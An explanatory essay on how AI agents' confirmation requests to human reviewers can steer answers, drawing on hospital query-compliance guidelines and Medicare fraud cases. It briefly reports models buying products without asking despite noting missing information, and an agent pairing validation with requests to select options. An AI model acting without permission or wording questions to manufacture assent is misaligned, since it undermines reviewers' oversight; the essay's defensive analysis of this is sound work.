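# How AI systems should pose questions to human reviewers without steering their answers

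## What a confirmation request is and how its wording can steer the answer

A confirmation request is a message in which an AI system asks a person, called the reviewer, to confirm a fact, choose an option or approve an action before it continues. An AI agent, which is a system built around a language model that can run commands, edit files, send messages and fill in forms on someone's behalf, may send one because it lacks an account number, can't choose between two workable designs, or is about to delete something. The agent usually treats the answer as settled, so even a quick one-word reply can have large consequences.

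Agents have to ask because nobody can write down every permission in advance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that new sub-goals turn up in the middle of a task and the outside world changes while the agent works. Of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined, 15 ask for approval while running. In an example from *Trustworthy agents*, Anthropic's model, Claude, is filing an expense claim when the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Developers encourage such questions. For example, OpenAI (2025), in its public description of how its models should behave, told them to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

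Agents stop for different reasons. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify half a million completed turns in Anthropic's Claude Code programming agent. When the agent stopped on its own, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarify a vague request in 13%, ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and seek approval before acting in 11%. How often agents ask also depends on the user's instructions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, agents asked a question in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review first and in 16% of those where the user told them to act.

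Who writes a request's wording depends on the type of request. For a permission prompt, Anthropic's toolkit for developers supplies the tool's name and the input Claude wants to give it, and the developer decides how to display them. For a clarifying question, Claude writes both the question and the answer options.

### Facts, preferences and permission

A request to a reviewer can seek a fact, which is true or false regardless of what the reviewer wants, or a preference among acceptable alternatives. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes this distinction for customer-service agents, treating order numbers, zip codes and tracking numbers as facts, and colors, shipping speeds and refund methods as preferences. The distinction matters because a reviewer can be wrong about a fact. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users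 answered 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The same task had succeeded when the agent asked no questions.

A request for permission seeks authority to act, which an agent does not get from knowing the facts and the person's tastes. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) describe a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted wide-toed sneaker. The sneaker fits her taste, but whether the agent may buy it without asking still depends on how good the product information is, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with what she normally pays, and whether the hurry is real. They had fifteen people play the shopper and pick the furthest step they would allow: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. "Confirm first" was the most common answer. The sixteen models they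 tested often bought anyway, even when their own output had marked the necessary product information as missing.

Sometimes one question mixes fact, preference and permission. Suppose an assistant cleaning a customer database finds two accounts with the same name and phone number but different birth dates, and asks whether to merge them. Whether the accounts belong to one person is a question of fact, since a clerk may have mistyped a date, or a father and son with the same name may share a phone. Which account number to keep is a matter of preference. Whether the assistant may go ahead is a matter of permission, and because a merge can be hard to undo, a manager might withhold it even when fairly sure of the match. A bare yes to "Merge?" could mean that the reviewer knows the customer, prefers a tidy database, or is permitting the merge on the assumption that the assistant has checked the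 match.

Researchers can separate the question of permission from the question of fact by fixing the facts beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants whether an assistant that finds "clearly junk or an obvious duplicate" should delete the item automatically, ask first, or never delete it. Because the question stipulates that the duplicate is obvious, participants only have to decide about permission. The database assistant can't fix the facts this way.

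### Leading questions and the answers they produce

A leading question is one whose wording, options or presentation points to a preferred answer. Most American courts use the definition in Black's Law Dictionary, which describes a leading question as one "that suggests the answer to the person being interrogated," according to *Is a closed ended question inherently a leading question*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. Black's adds that this is especially true of yes/no questions, which has caused some confusion, but most jurisdictions hold that a yes/no question is not leading in itself. It becomes leading when the examiner makes clear which answer they want.

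Police guidance is stricter. The College of Policing's *Non-leading approach to questioning* (2020) counts "did he hit him with a pint glass?" as leading, because the officer introduces the pint glass, and recommends asking how he hit him. The stricter standard seems to suit confirmation requests better, since a reviewer has no opposing lawyer to object to a leading question.

Part of the bias toward yes comes from acquiescence, a person's tendency to agree with a statement or say yes regardless of its content. Hill and Roberts describe this tendency in survey respondents in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. Acquiescence makes approval somewhat more likely even when the question is fairly worded, as in "Should I merge these?", because yes is the answer that lets the merge go ahead.

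Manufactured assent is a yes that a reviewer gives because of how the question was asked, and would not have given to a neutral version. False approval is a yes to something wrong or harmful. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. Someone hurried into approving a merge that happens to be correct has given manufactured assent but not false approval. False approval occurs without manufactured assent when a reviewer reads a fair request, studies both accounts and still approves something wrong.

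False approval is easier to detect than manufactured assent, provided someone later learns the truth. A single answer cannot reveal manufactured assent, because that depends on how the reviewer would have answered a question they never saw. Detecting it requires putting different wordings to comparable people and comparing their answers. A high approval rate is not proof of either problem. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but excellent proposals could produce that rate as easily as inattentive users could.

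### Saying yes more often and judging better

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 proposed merges, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. A change in wording can make the reviewer say yes more often across the board, or it can help the reviewer tell the right merges from the wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgments under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each. If H is the share of right merges that the reviewer approves and F the share of wrong ones, then

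d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)  and  c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the reviewer discriminates. The second, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying yes, and a negative value means a readiness to approve. Some invented figures show how they come apart:

| Wording | Right merges approved (of 100) | Wrong merges approved (of 100) | d′ | c |
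|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 25 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Leading | 88 | 43 | 1.35 | −0.5 |
| More informative | 88 | 12 | 2.35 | 0 |

The leading and informative wordings do equally well on correct merges, but the leading wording gives the reviewer no information and lets through 18 more mistakes than the original wording.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar split with real people. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation (the asker's own openly stated view of which answer is best) from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation. Those who got recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was present. Neither their ability to tell real themes from false ones nor their overall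 accuracy differed significantly from the other groups', so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed the shift. Knowing the task better improved participants' ability to tell real themes from false ones but did not change how much evidence they needed. The task was a word puzzle rather than the approval of an agent's actions, but both measures apply directly to approvals.

More yeses can sometimes be good, though. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from an AI and finds that a general readiness to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than they are. In the invented example, if 950 of 1,000 proposed merges are right, the leading wording cuts total mistakes from 250 to about 135, because the reviewer turns down far fewer good merges. But it also raises the number of wrong merges that go through from about 12 to about 21. Whether that is a good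 trade depends on how much harm a wrong merge does. A company that thinks the trade is good can make it openly, by letting the assistant merge certain accounts without asking. If the company slants the question instead, everyone is left believing that a person checked.

### Where a request can steer

Almost any part of a confirmation request can steer the reviewer's answer. A subject line that reads "Duplicate customer found" states a conclusion before the reviewer sees any evidence. The choice of evidence can also steer the answer, even if every statement is true. For example, the assistant might list the matching name and phone number but leave out the birth dates.

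Interpretation added to the evidence is harder to spot. The hospital standard, AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), requires someone asking a doctor about a heart rate of 120 to write "120" rather than "tachycardia" (a racing heart), because that word would be the asker's interpretation of the number. The database assistant also adds interpretation if it reports "a typo in the birth date" when it has only seen two different dates.

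A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, so that any direct answer accepts it. The General Medical Council's *Survey design best practice* gives the example "How good was this course?", which implies that the course was good, whatever answers follow.

The answer options can exclude a view. If the only options are "Merge now" and "Merge tonight", a reviewer who thinks these are two people has no way to say so. Anthropic's question tool gives the reviewer two to four options written by Claude, and the developer has to add any "Other" box for free text. Order and emphasis also influence the choice among the options given, as when "Merge" is a large green button at the top and "Keep separate" is beneath it in small gray type. Praise can have the same effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an AI agent that helps people reflect on their plans, and found that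 in 45% of the turns where the agent moved to close a discussion, it also offered validation, endorsing an option while asking the person to select it.

The default is the action taken when the reviewer gives no clear answer. In sample code from Anthropic, any answer other than "y" counts as a refusal. If any answer other than "n" counted as approval instead, a stray keystroke would merge two customer records. A request can also steer the answer by giving the stakes for only one side. "Unmerged duplicates cause billing errors" is a reason to approve the merge, but it omits what a wrong merge would cause.

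The timing of a request matters even if its wording is fair. Wang and colleagues describe how a single programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. A reviewer will probably read a merge request less carefully if it is the thirtieth prompt of the afternoon than if it is the first.

Finally, an assistant can steer the answer by asking again after a no. "Are you sure you want to keep the duplicate?" adds no evidence and signals that the first answer was unwelcome. Repetition makes a yes more likely even when the reviewer feels no pressure. If a wavering reviewer says yes 30% of the time, more or less at random, an assistant that asks up to three times and stops at the first yes will get a yes about two-thirds of the time.

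### Two faulty versions of the merge request

Here is a leading version of the database assistant's question:

> Duplicate customer found. These two accounts have the same name and phone number. Merge them to keep your records clean? [Merge – recommended] [Skip]

The request leaves out the birth dates, which are the only evidence against the merge and the reason for asking. Its title presents as a finding something the assistant does not know. "Skip" sounds like putting off a chore, so a reviewer who believes these are two customers has no button for saying so.

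A presupposing version can look much fairer:

> Which birth date should I keep when I merge these two accounts?

Suppose the assistant prints both dates underneath, so the reviewer can see the evidence. The question still doesn't let the reviewer decide whether to merge the accounts. The merge goes ahead whichever date the reviewer picks, and the only way to object is to refuse the question. The wording reduces an uncertain fact and a request for permission to a minor preference between dates. The assistant will then treat the answer as approval for a merge the reviewer never approved. If the accounts belong to a father and son, picking either date will put one man's orders under the other's name.

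### Older professions with the same problem

Evidence on how wording affects answers comes from hospital record-keeping, survey research and investigative interviewing, which all depend on answers that a careless asker can distort. Hospital staff send doctors queries, which are written or spoken questions asking them to clarify a patient's record. The answers feed into billing, so a hospital can profit from one answer over another, and two American professional bodies, AHIMA and ACDIS, set rules for the wording. Survey researchers can give different wordings to random halves of a sample and compare the answers. The Pew Research Center says forty years of such research have shown that question writing, which surveyors long treated as an art, involves a good deal of science. Researchers who study interviewing can show people an event and count the errors in their accounts. The College of Policing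 draws on twenty studies of misleading questions, which on balance found that the wording can lead witnesses to report things they never saw. An AI asking its user is in a different position from these askers. A doctor has examined the patient and generally knows more than the person sending the query, but a reviewer may know much less than the agent about files the agent has just read. A survey answer is pooled with a thousand others, while an agent may act on its answer within seconds. A police officer interviews a given witness a handful of times about something the officer did not do, while an agent may ask the same person dozens of times in a day, usually about its own proposal.

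## Hospital rules for questions to doctors, and the legal cases behind them

When a patient leaves an American hospital, staff called coders turn the medical record into the standard codes that go on the bill. Coders can't diagnose patients, so if the record shows that a patient needed oxygen for three days but no doctor has written down a condition that explains it, someone has to send the doctor a question, called a query. Many of the people who send queries work in clinical documentation integrity (CDI), the hospital function that checks whether records are complete and accurate. They also send queries when two notes conflict, when a diagnosis is too vague to code, or when the record contains little evidence for a diagnosis.

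### What an answer is worth

Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, pays a hospital one sum for each stay. The sum depends largely on a payment category based on the main diagnosis, any surgery and the secondary diagnoses, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Integra Med Analytics LLC v. Providence Health & Services* (9th Cir. 2021). A secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or major complication can raise the payment considerably. A trial judge's order, reprinted in Integra Med Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2020), repeats the complaint's estimate that the increase is $1,000 to $25,000 per claim.

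Doctors don't naturally write in the payment system's terms. For example, a doctor could reasonably describe some confused elderly patients as having either acute delirium, which counts as a complication, or encephalopathy (brain dysfunction caused by an underlying illness), which counts as a major complication. A query asking the doctor to be more specific may therefore both correct the record and raise the bill.

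In 2007 the agency that runs Medicare, known as CMS, cut its standard payment, lengthened the list of secondary diagnoses that increase it, and said it expected hospitals to change their documentation in response. It saw nothing wrong with hospitals "taking full advantage of coding opportunities to maximize Medicare payment," provided the medical record supported the codes. So the person writing a query to a doctor often has a lawful reason to prefer one answer. An AI agent that can finish its task only if the reviewer says yes is in a similar position.

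Once a doctor has answered a properly written query and signed it into the permanent record, the coder can bill from that answer even if the diagnosis appears nowhere else.

### Titles, evidence and emphasis

Two professional bodies write the main rules for queries: AHIMA, short for the American Health Information Management Association, and ACDIS, the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists. They published the current version, *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026 Update)*, in August 2026. They call a query "compliant" if it follows the guidelines.

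Under the rules, a hospital may title a question to a doctor "CDI provider query - respiratory status" but not "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure," because the second title names a diagnosis before the query presents any evidence.

A query must never mention how an answer would affect payment, the hospital's quality scores, or the odds of an insurer refusing the claim, because none of these helps determine whether the patient has the condition. That reasoning works for questions of fact but shouldn't be applied to requests for permission. A reviewer deciding whether an agent may merge two customer accounts, for example, needs to know that the merge is hard to undo. The ban also has a gap, because general discussions with doctors about documentation don't count as queries. A hospital could teach its doctors which words increase payment, then send them queries that don't mention payment,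 without breaking this particular rule.

Every query has to present the findings that prompted it, called clinical indicators, and should cite where in the record each one came from. The sender must report these findings without interpreting them, so they can't write "tachycardia" for a heart rate of 120 or "anemia" for a hemoglobin of 10 g/dL. They may, however, quote a radiologist's description of a lung scan. AHIMA and ACDIS set no minimum number of findings, but they forbid choosing or omitting findings in a way that could push the doctor toward an answer. This may matter more than the ban on diagnostic words, because a doctor can easily disagree with the word "anemia" but, when busy, may not notice that a test result was left out.

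Despite the ban on interpretation, a query may print the official criteria for a diagnosis at the end, with their source, as long as nothing marks a preferred answer. AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2022 Update)* says in its question-and-answer pages that this gives doctors easy access to the criteria and is not leading. That seems right for staging kidney disease, since the doctor has to look up the ranges anyway. But if a query reports a heart rate of 120 and prints beneath it one set of sepsis criteria that includes a heart rate above 90, it leaves the doctor very little to interpret, even though the sender has not interpreted the number.

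Senders may not use bold type, underlining, arrows or highlighting to draw attention to a finding or an answer, except where the formatting is already in the record. If the laboratory system printed an abnormal result in red, the query may keep the red, though a hospital can choose to remove it. The doctor would have seen the same red in the chart, so the exception probably does little harm. The exception would be riskier for an AI agent, which may have written the file it is quoting.

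### Which answers to offer

A multiple-choice query may list only answers that the findings support. AHIMA and ACDIS give the example of a patient with a low sodium level of 122. The sender must not offer hypernatremia (high sodium) as a choice. An obviously wrong option would make the list look balanced without giving the doctor a real alternative.

The doctor must always be able to give an answer that isn't on the list, usually through a line such as "Other, please specify." A separate choice, "unable to determine," means the doctor can't reach a conclusion because the data are insufficient. It doesn't mean "possible" or "unable to rule out," which have their own meanings under the coding rules. Senders must include "unable to determine" in yes/no questions about whether a condition was present when the patient was admitted, but it is optional in multiple-choice queries.

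The evidence in the admission example is mixed. A patient came in after a fall with a broken thigh bone. The admitting nurse noted a productive cough and a low-grade fever over the previous day or two. The chest X-ray taken on admission was clear, but a second one on day two showed signs of infection in the left lung, and a doctor's note on day three recorded pneumonia. The query lists these findings and asks whether the pneumonia was present on admission, with the answers "Yes," "No" and "Unable to determine." Because a doctor has already diagnosed pneumonia, the query doesn't suggest a diagnosis and asks only about the timing.

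Yes/no queries are allowed only when the diagnosis is already in the record. A sender may use one to ask the treating doctor about a pathologist's finding of kidney cancer, or to ask whether a documented urinary infection came from the patient's catheter. A dietitian's note of malnutrition isn't enough, because dietitians aren't authorized to make that diagnosis, so the sender has to use multiple choice. The 2022 text from AHIMA and ACDIS lists yes/no questions about new diagnoses, along with bolding and highlighting, among the ways of directing a doctor to a specific response. The concern makes sense because people tend to agree with what they are asked. If a doctor clicks yes to "Does this patient have acute respiratory failure?", the wording of the diagnosis came entirely from the sender.

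Applied to the two customer accounts with matching names and different birth dates, the rules would produce something like this:

> Customer accounts 20418 and 31177
>
> Both account pages show the same name and phone number. The birth date is 14 March 1958 on the first and 14 March 1985 on the second.
>
> How many customers do these accounts belong to?
>
> [One] [Two] [Unable to determine] [Other: please specify]

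The last two digits of the year are swapped, which looks like a typing error, but 27 years is also a plausible gap between a father and son. An assistant following the hospital rules would show the reviewer the dates without suggesting either explanation. It would also have to ask separately for permission to merge the records. Hospital queries don't need a separate request for permission because they ask only what is true of the patient.

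### One diagnosis plus "other"

AHIMA and ACDIS allow a multiple-choice query with a single named diagnosis, as long as the doctor can also write in another answer. In one of their examples, a patient with advanced chronic lung disease uses oxygen at home at two liters a minute and stays on the same amount in the hospital, with blood oxygen in the usual range. The query asks the doctor to clarify the patient's respiratory status and offers "Chronic respiratory failure" and "Other explanation of clinical findings (please specify)."

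This example is hard to distinguish from the yes/no question that AHIMA and ACDIS forbid, because the sender supplies a new diagnosis and the doctor either accepts it or doesn't. Accepting takes one click, while declining requires writing an alternative explanation. The wording makes this slightly worse, since a doctor who thinks the oxygen use deserves no further label has no "other explanation" to offer. In 2022 the two organizations published a similar example that also listed a milder alternative, "Chronic respiratory insufficiency." The 2026 version adds more evidence about the patient's oxygen levels and drops that option without explaining why.

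The authors gave two reasons for the general rule in 2022. The first is that "occasionally there may be only one reasonable option." This is fair, because if the evidence fits a single condition, adding wrong answers to the list would be a kind of pretense. The second is that offering a diagnosis supported by the cited findings does not introduce new information. This is less convincing, because although the findings may already be in the chart, the diagnosis is new, and it is what the hospital bills for.

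The rule would be easier to defend if a single-diagnosis list also had to include "unable to determine" and "no additional diagnosis." Both are always possible, so neither is a decoy. "Unable to determine" is already allowed. The 2022 answers to readers suggested that a doctor who finds a query unnecessary could say so under "other," and that hospitals might add "no further clarification is needed" as a separate choice. Requiring such a choice would add one line to the list. Survey researchers have tested how such options affect people's answers, and their results are better evidence than anyone's sense of what looks fair.

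Another fix would be to ask an open question. AHIMA and ACDIS permit open questions in any circumstance but don't prefer them, because the replies can be difficult to interpret. Their sample query describes a patient with confusion, fast breathing, a temperature of 38.5°C, a high white cell count and bacteria in the blood, then asks the doctor to name the conditions under treatment. It doesn't mention sepsis, though many clinicians would think of it. An AI agent has less reason than a hospital coder to avoid open questions, since a language model can usually interpret a free-text reply and can ask what an unclear one meant.

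### Does the order of the options matter?

AHIMA and ACDIS let senders list answers "in any order," but in the technology section of their guidelines, they forbid using order to direct the doctor toward a preferred response. They don't explain why the two rules differ.

The two rules are compatible. A sender may choose any order that isn't used to steer the doctor, and the general rules for templates also prohibit structuring options to direct the doctor. There is some reason to be stricter about software, because a person typing a query may put the most likely diagnosis first out of habit, while a program that sorts by payment does it thousands of times. But hospital staff mostly use templates, which repeat their order as reliably as a program does.

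The rule is also difficult to enforce on a single query. If encephalopathy is listed above delirium, the reason could be reverse alphabetical order, clinical likelihood, or payment. An auditor would need to check several hundred queries to see how often the best-paid answer comes first. For software, it would be simpler to shuffle the options or order them by a rule that ignores payment, such as disease stage from mild to severe. Giving senders complete freedom over the order seems hard to justify when a neutral order takes no extra effort.

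### Asking again after an answer

In 2022, AHIMA and ACDIS called it noncompliant to keep sending the same query, to one doctor or several, until somebody gave the desired response. The 2026 version instead judges repeat queries by "intent and pattern, not by number alone." A hospital breaks the rule if it sends the same or a substantially similar query to pressure a doctor or to override or get around the doctor's judgment. It may ask again when new clinical information arrives or when the first answer wasn't specific enough. For example, if a doctor confirms heart failure, the hospital may send a second query about the type.

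The new rule allows for follow-up questions, which are often legitimate, but it is harder to apply because the hospital's files don't record why a message was sent. A sender can describe almost any second attempt as a request for more specificity. AHIMA and ACDIS wrote a firmer version for technology. If an automated query doesn't get the desired answer and there are no new clinical indicators, staff may not follow up by hand with the same doctor or a different one solely to override that answer. An auditor can check whether there was a new finding between the two messages. This standard is easy to adapt to an AI agent, which would ask again after a no only if it could point to something the reviewer hadn't seen.

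Livanta's *Higher-Weighted Diagnosis Related Groups (HWDRG) Validation* (2024), a bulletin from the contractor that reviewed such hospital claims for Medicare, told hospitals that if a physician answers "unable to determine," they should not take the same question to a different physician. AHIMA and ACDIS let hospitals decide case by case whether to escalate such an answer, usually to someone more senior, but said in 2022 that escalation should not direct or intimidate the doctor. Even so, if doctors get a call from a supervisor when they answer "unable to determine" but not when they give a diagnosis, they will learn to give a diagnosis.

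Spoken queries follow the same rules. Someone has to record who was present, what evidence the person asking gave, how they asked the question, which answers they offered and what the doctor replied. In the sample record, the staff member describes low oxygen and labored breathing, then asks which condition the doctor is monitoring and treating. The doctor is the first to name "acute hypoxic respiratory failure."

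### Queries written by language models

A short section of the 2022 guidelines already applied the same rules to queries from artificial intelligence. The 2026 version has a much fuller section, which mentions large language models that draft or deliver queries.

Its definition of a query covers any message that presents a doctor with a specific diagnosis or documentation option for a specific patient's visit. Vendors may call the message a prompt, a nudge, an advisory or an alert, and it may appear while the doctor is still typing. The definition excludes general reference material that doesn't direct the doctor toward a response for that patient. When in doubt, the hospital should treat the message as a query. Developers of AI agents could use a similar rule, because a "suggestion" with an Accept button can function as a confirmation request without looking like one.

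Automated queries have to meet the same standard as handwritten ones. They need sourced, uninterpreted findings, a neutral title, supported answer options and room for another explanation, and they shouldn't fill in the answer field in advance. Rana Abuzir of AHIMA, who worked on the update, defends holding people and technology to the same standard in *Note from the ACDIS Director* (Hendren, 2026).

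The managers who own the process are accountable for every query that reaches a doctor, including those no human read first. Hospitals that don't review queries before sending them should audit them regularly afterward. AHIMA and ACDIS warn hospitals not to assume that a purchased tool complies with the rules, because its settings, training data or design may favor some answers or put payment ahead of accuracy. When an auditor finds a bad automated query, the hospital should correct it through the same process it uses for queries written by people.

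These guidelines are sensible, but they don't require the most useful test, which is to send two wordings of a query to comparable doctors and see whether the answers differ. The auditors look only for leading language, badly sourced findings and poorly constructed options, all of which they can find by reading. A language model could learn phrasings that pass every item on the checklist and still produce more yeses than the evidence justifies. The guidelines also set no sample size or error rate, so an audit of ten queries a year might satisfy them.

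### Who wrote the standard, and what changed

A version of the brief existed by February 2013, according to a webinar handout from AHA Coding Clinic (2018), and a 2016 version replaced it. AHIMA and ACDIS issued further versions in 2019 and 2022. They published a draft of the latest version in April 2026, and Hendren reports that close to 200 individuals and groups commented on it. The Journal of AHIMA's *ACDIS/AHIMA Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026) calls the brief the recommended industry standard.

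The April draft of AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026)* lists the main changes from 2022, which cover repeat queries, technology, earlier hospital visits, and outside reviewers. It defines "mining" more carefully, as searching old records for diagnoses to bring into the current one when nothing in the current record prompted the search. The draft also relaxes a requirement without listing the change. In 2022, every yes/no query needed an "unable to determine" option. In the draft, only yes/no queries about admission need it, and others can offer a free-text line instead.

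The 2026 brief nearly reverses the 2022 brief's position on outside reviewers. The 2022 brief told insurers and auditors to use it when reviewing records, including when deciding to deny claims. Insurers then challenged diagnoses by attacking the queries behind them, and an addendum in October 2023 responded to those challenges. The 2026 brief says that nobody should use it as a basis for denying a claim, and that "substantial compliance" is enough. A minor formatting error or one missing date doesn't make a query noncompliant if its essential parts are sound.

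It is reasonable that a hospital shouldn't lose payment for treating a real illness because someone forgot a date. But most of the twelve people credited with the standard belong to the profession that sends the queries, and one is listed with an MD. They wrote the standard for their own members' questions and asked insurers, who have an opposing financial interest, not to enforce it. That doesn't make the rules wrong, and several go against hospitals' interests, but a rule that favors the sender, like the one allowing a single diagnosis, deserves some extra suspicion.

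The standard is based on professional judgment. Its reference list consists of coding rules, ethics standards and other guidance from the field, and includes no experiment comparing two ways of asking a question. The brief states that it is neither legally binding nor prescriptive, but it still has practical force. Livanta restated the 2022 rules for hospitals while its auditors were checking billing claims that hospitals had adjusted to a higher payment.

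So developers of AI agents can use the guidelines as a good list of the places where a question might steer the answer, compiled by people who have read a great many questions. The guidelines don't measure how much each of those places matters.

### What the False Claims Act reaches

The federal False Claims Act lets the government recover money from those who knowingly submit false claims for payment. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A badly worded query doesn't violate the act by itself. A plaintiff has to show, among other things, that there was a false statement or fraudulent conduct, that the defendant had the required knowledge, and that the statement or conduct caused the government to pay.

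In the terms used for confirmation requests, the Act targets false approval and can't easily be used against manufactured assent. If a leading query pushes a doctor to record an illness the patient really has, the resulting bill is still true. The wording of queries therefore matters in court mainly as evidence of a scheme.

In the case most directly about wording, Good Samaritan Hospital agreed in March 2012 to pay $793,548 to settle allegations under the act. Integra Med Analytics' petition quotes the Justice Department as saying that employees "used leading questions" to get doctors to record malnutrition, the answer the hospital wanted. Because the case was settled, this is the government's account and not a court's finding.

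### Kaiser Permanente and diagnoses added after the visit

The Kaiser Permanente case involved much more money and a different part of Medicare. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private health plans a fixed monthly amount for each member, with higher payments for sicker members. Plans report how sick their members are through diagnosis codes, which must come from face-to-face visits. For outpatient visits, the condition must have required or affected the patient's care at that visit.

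The government sued Kaiser in October 2021. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes the alleged scheme. Between 2009 and 2018, the government alleged, Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it hadn't yet submitted, then sent doctors "queries" urging them to add those diagnoses to the record of a visit that was already over. The queries often came months after the visit, and sometimes more than a year after. Many of the added diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit.

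The government also alleged that Kaiser got doctors to comply by setting goals for individual physicians and facilities, singling out those who fell short, telling them that missing diagnoses cost money, and tying bonuses to the goals. Kaiser's own doctors and compliance office had allegedly raised concerns.

On January 14, 2026, the Justice Department announced that Kaiser affiliates would pay a $556 million settlement, of which $95 million goes to the whistleblowers. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* calls this the largest Medicare Advantage fraud settlement to date. Kaiser admitted no liability, as Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports. The Justice Department states that the claims are allegations only, and no court decided whether they were true.

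If the allegations are accurate, better wording would not have fixed much, because a neutral title and an "other" box do little to help a doctor whose bonus depends on the answer and who is trying to remember a visit from last year. The current guidelines would have ruled out some of the alleged conduct, since they prohibit mining and mentions of payment, but they mostly don't cover performance targets or doctors' pay.

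### The Integra Med Analytics suits

Integra Med Analytics, a data company that looked for fraud in Medicare billing records, sued two hospital systems, Baylor Scott & White in Texas and Providence in the western states. The federal government declined to join either suit, according to Baker Donelson's *Plausibility Requirement for Pleading in FCA Cases Remains a Viable Defensive Tool* (Baylor) and RACmonitor's *Court Poised to Rule on Motions to Dismiss Key Whistleblower Case* (Providence). Both suits centered on three major complications: encephalopathy, respiratory failure and severe malnutrition.

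Integra alleged that Baylor had submitted $61.8 million in false claims. It said Baylor trained doctors to use "magic words" that qualified for higher payment and told them, "Your hospital data will determine your income!" When doctors didn't use the words, staff sent them clarification sheets on which most of the choices would raise the payment. Progress notes for plastic surgery patients listed severe malnutrition as an option, and doctors at three Baylor hospitals gave 6.56% of those patients the diagnosis, more than eight times the national rate. A former employee said that doctors were "told and told and told," and often recorded acute respiratory failure under pressure from documentation staff.

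Integra's most interesting statistic is that doctors who treated patients at both Baylor and non-Baylor hospitals were far more likely to diagnose one of the three conditions when working at Baylor. If that is right, something about working there changed doctors' answers, much as a change in a question's wording might, but we still don't know which answers were correct.

The trial court dismissed the suit in August 2019, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, affirmed the dismissal in May 2020. The judges found that the statistics were consistent with fraud but equally consistent with Baylor adopting the 2007 payment rules sooner than other hospitals. Other hospitals' rates had risen every year and were within a few percentage points of Baylor's by 2017. The court also thought that CMS had encouraged tip sheets, training and non-leading requests for clarification. Integra's sample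 claims listed patient details and a diagnosis but did not show what made each claim false. The American Hospital Association's *Appeals court dismisses FCA qui tam suit based on statistics* (2020) quotes the judges as saying that statistics can be reliable signs of fraud, but that a plaintiff must still supply particular details of the scheme.

Integra then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It argued that other hospitals' rising rates might also reflect improper billing, and pointed to settlements from the same period. That is a decent reply to the "ahead of its peers" theory, because bad practices can spread through an industry too.

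The Providence suit got further. A trial judge let the main claim proceed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2021 and ordered the complaint dismissed. Providence had reported at least one of the three complications on about 17% of its Medicare claims, compared with 10% elsewhere. The judges assumed, as they must at that stage, that this gap was real, that it wasn't due to chance or sicker patients, and that consultants had trained staff to send queries encouraging better-paid wording. But they would not assume that doctors had recorded conditions their patients didn't have, because the higher rate had an obvious, ordinary business explanation: Providence had hired consultants to improve its billing. Integra had also alleged "leading queries" without giving an example of one used at Providence.

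Neither court found that the queries were neutral or that leading a doctor is lawful. The suits ended before anyone could examine the queries and the charts together, and neither appeals court made its opinion a general precedent. The judges ran into the problem of distinguishing better judgment from a greater readiness to say yes. A hospital's diagnosis rate rises whether its queries help doctors notice real illnesses or lead them to diagnose illnesses their patients don't have. Billing totals look the same in both cases, so someone has to check individual patients to tell which happened.

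### Agreement rates as a target

A hospital can easily count how often doctors accept the diagnosis a query proposes, but a high rate doesn't show whether its documentation staff asked fair questions. The same is true of a high approval rate for an AI agent's prompts. AHIMA and ACDIS recommend tracking how many queries doctors answer and how quickly. They don't ask hospitals to track how often doctors agree, and they give no figure for it.

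An agreement target could lead doctors to accept more unsupported diagnoses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital sends 100 queries, each proposing a diagnosis, and a careful review of the charts would support 80 of them. Under the current wording, doctors accept 76 of the supported diagnoses and 4 of the unsupported ones, for an agreement rate of 80%. The hospital then sets a target of 90%, and staff reword the queries to raise agreement. Doctors now accept 78 supported diagnoses and 14 unsupported ones. The rate rises to 92%, which meets the target, but ten of the 12 additional diagnoses are unsupported.

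Staff could also reach the target honestly by asking only when the answer is obvious, but then they wouldn't ask about the doubtful cases, where a doctor's judgment is most valuable. The target would probably also discourage queries that challenge a diagnosis. Livanta gives the example of a patient with documented pneumonia who received only one dose of antibiotics. A query might lead the doctor to withdraw the diagnosis, and it isn't clear whether a hospital should count that as agreement.

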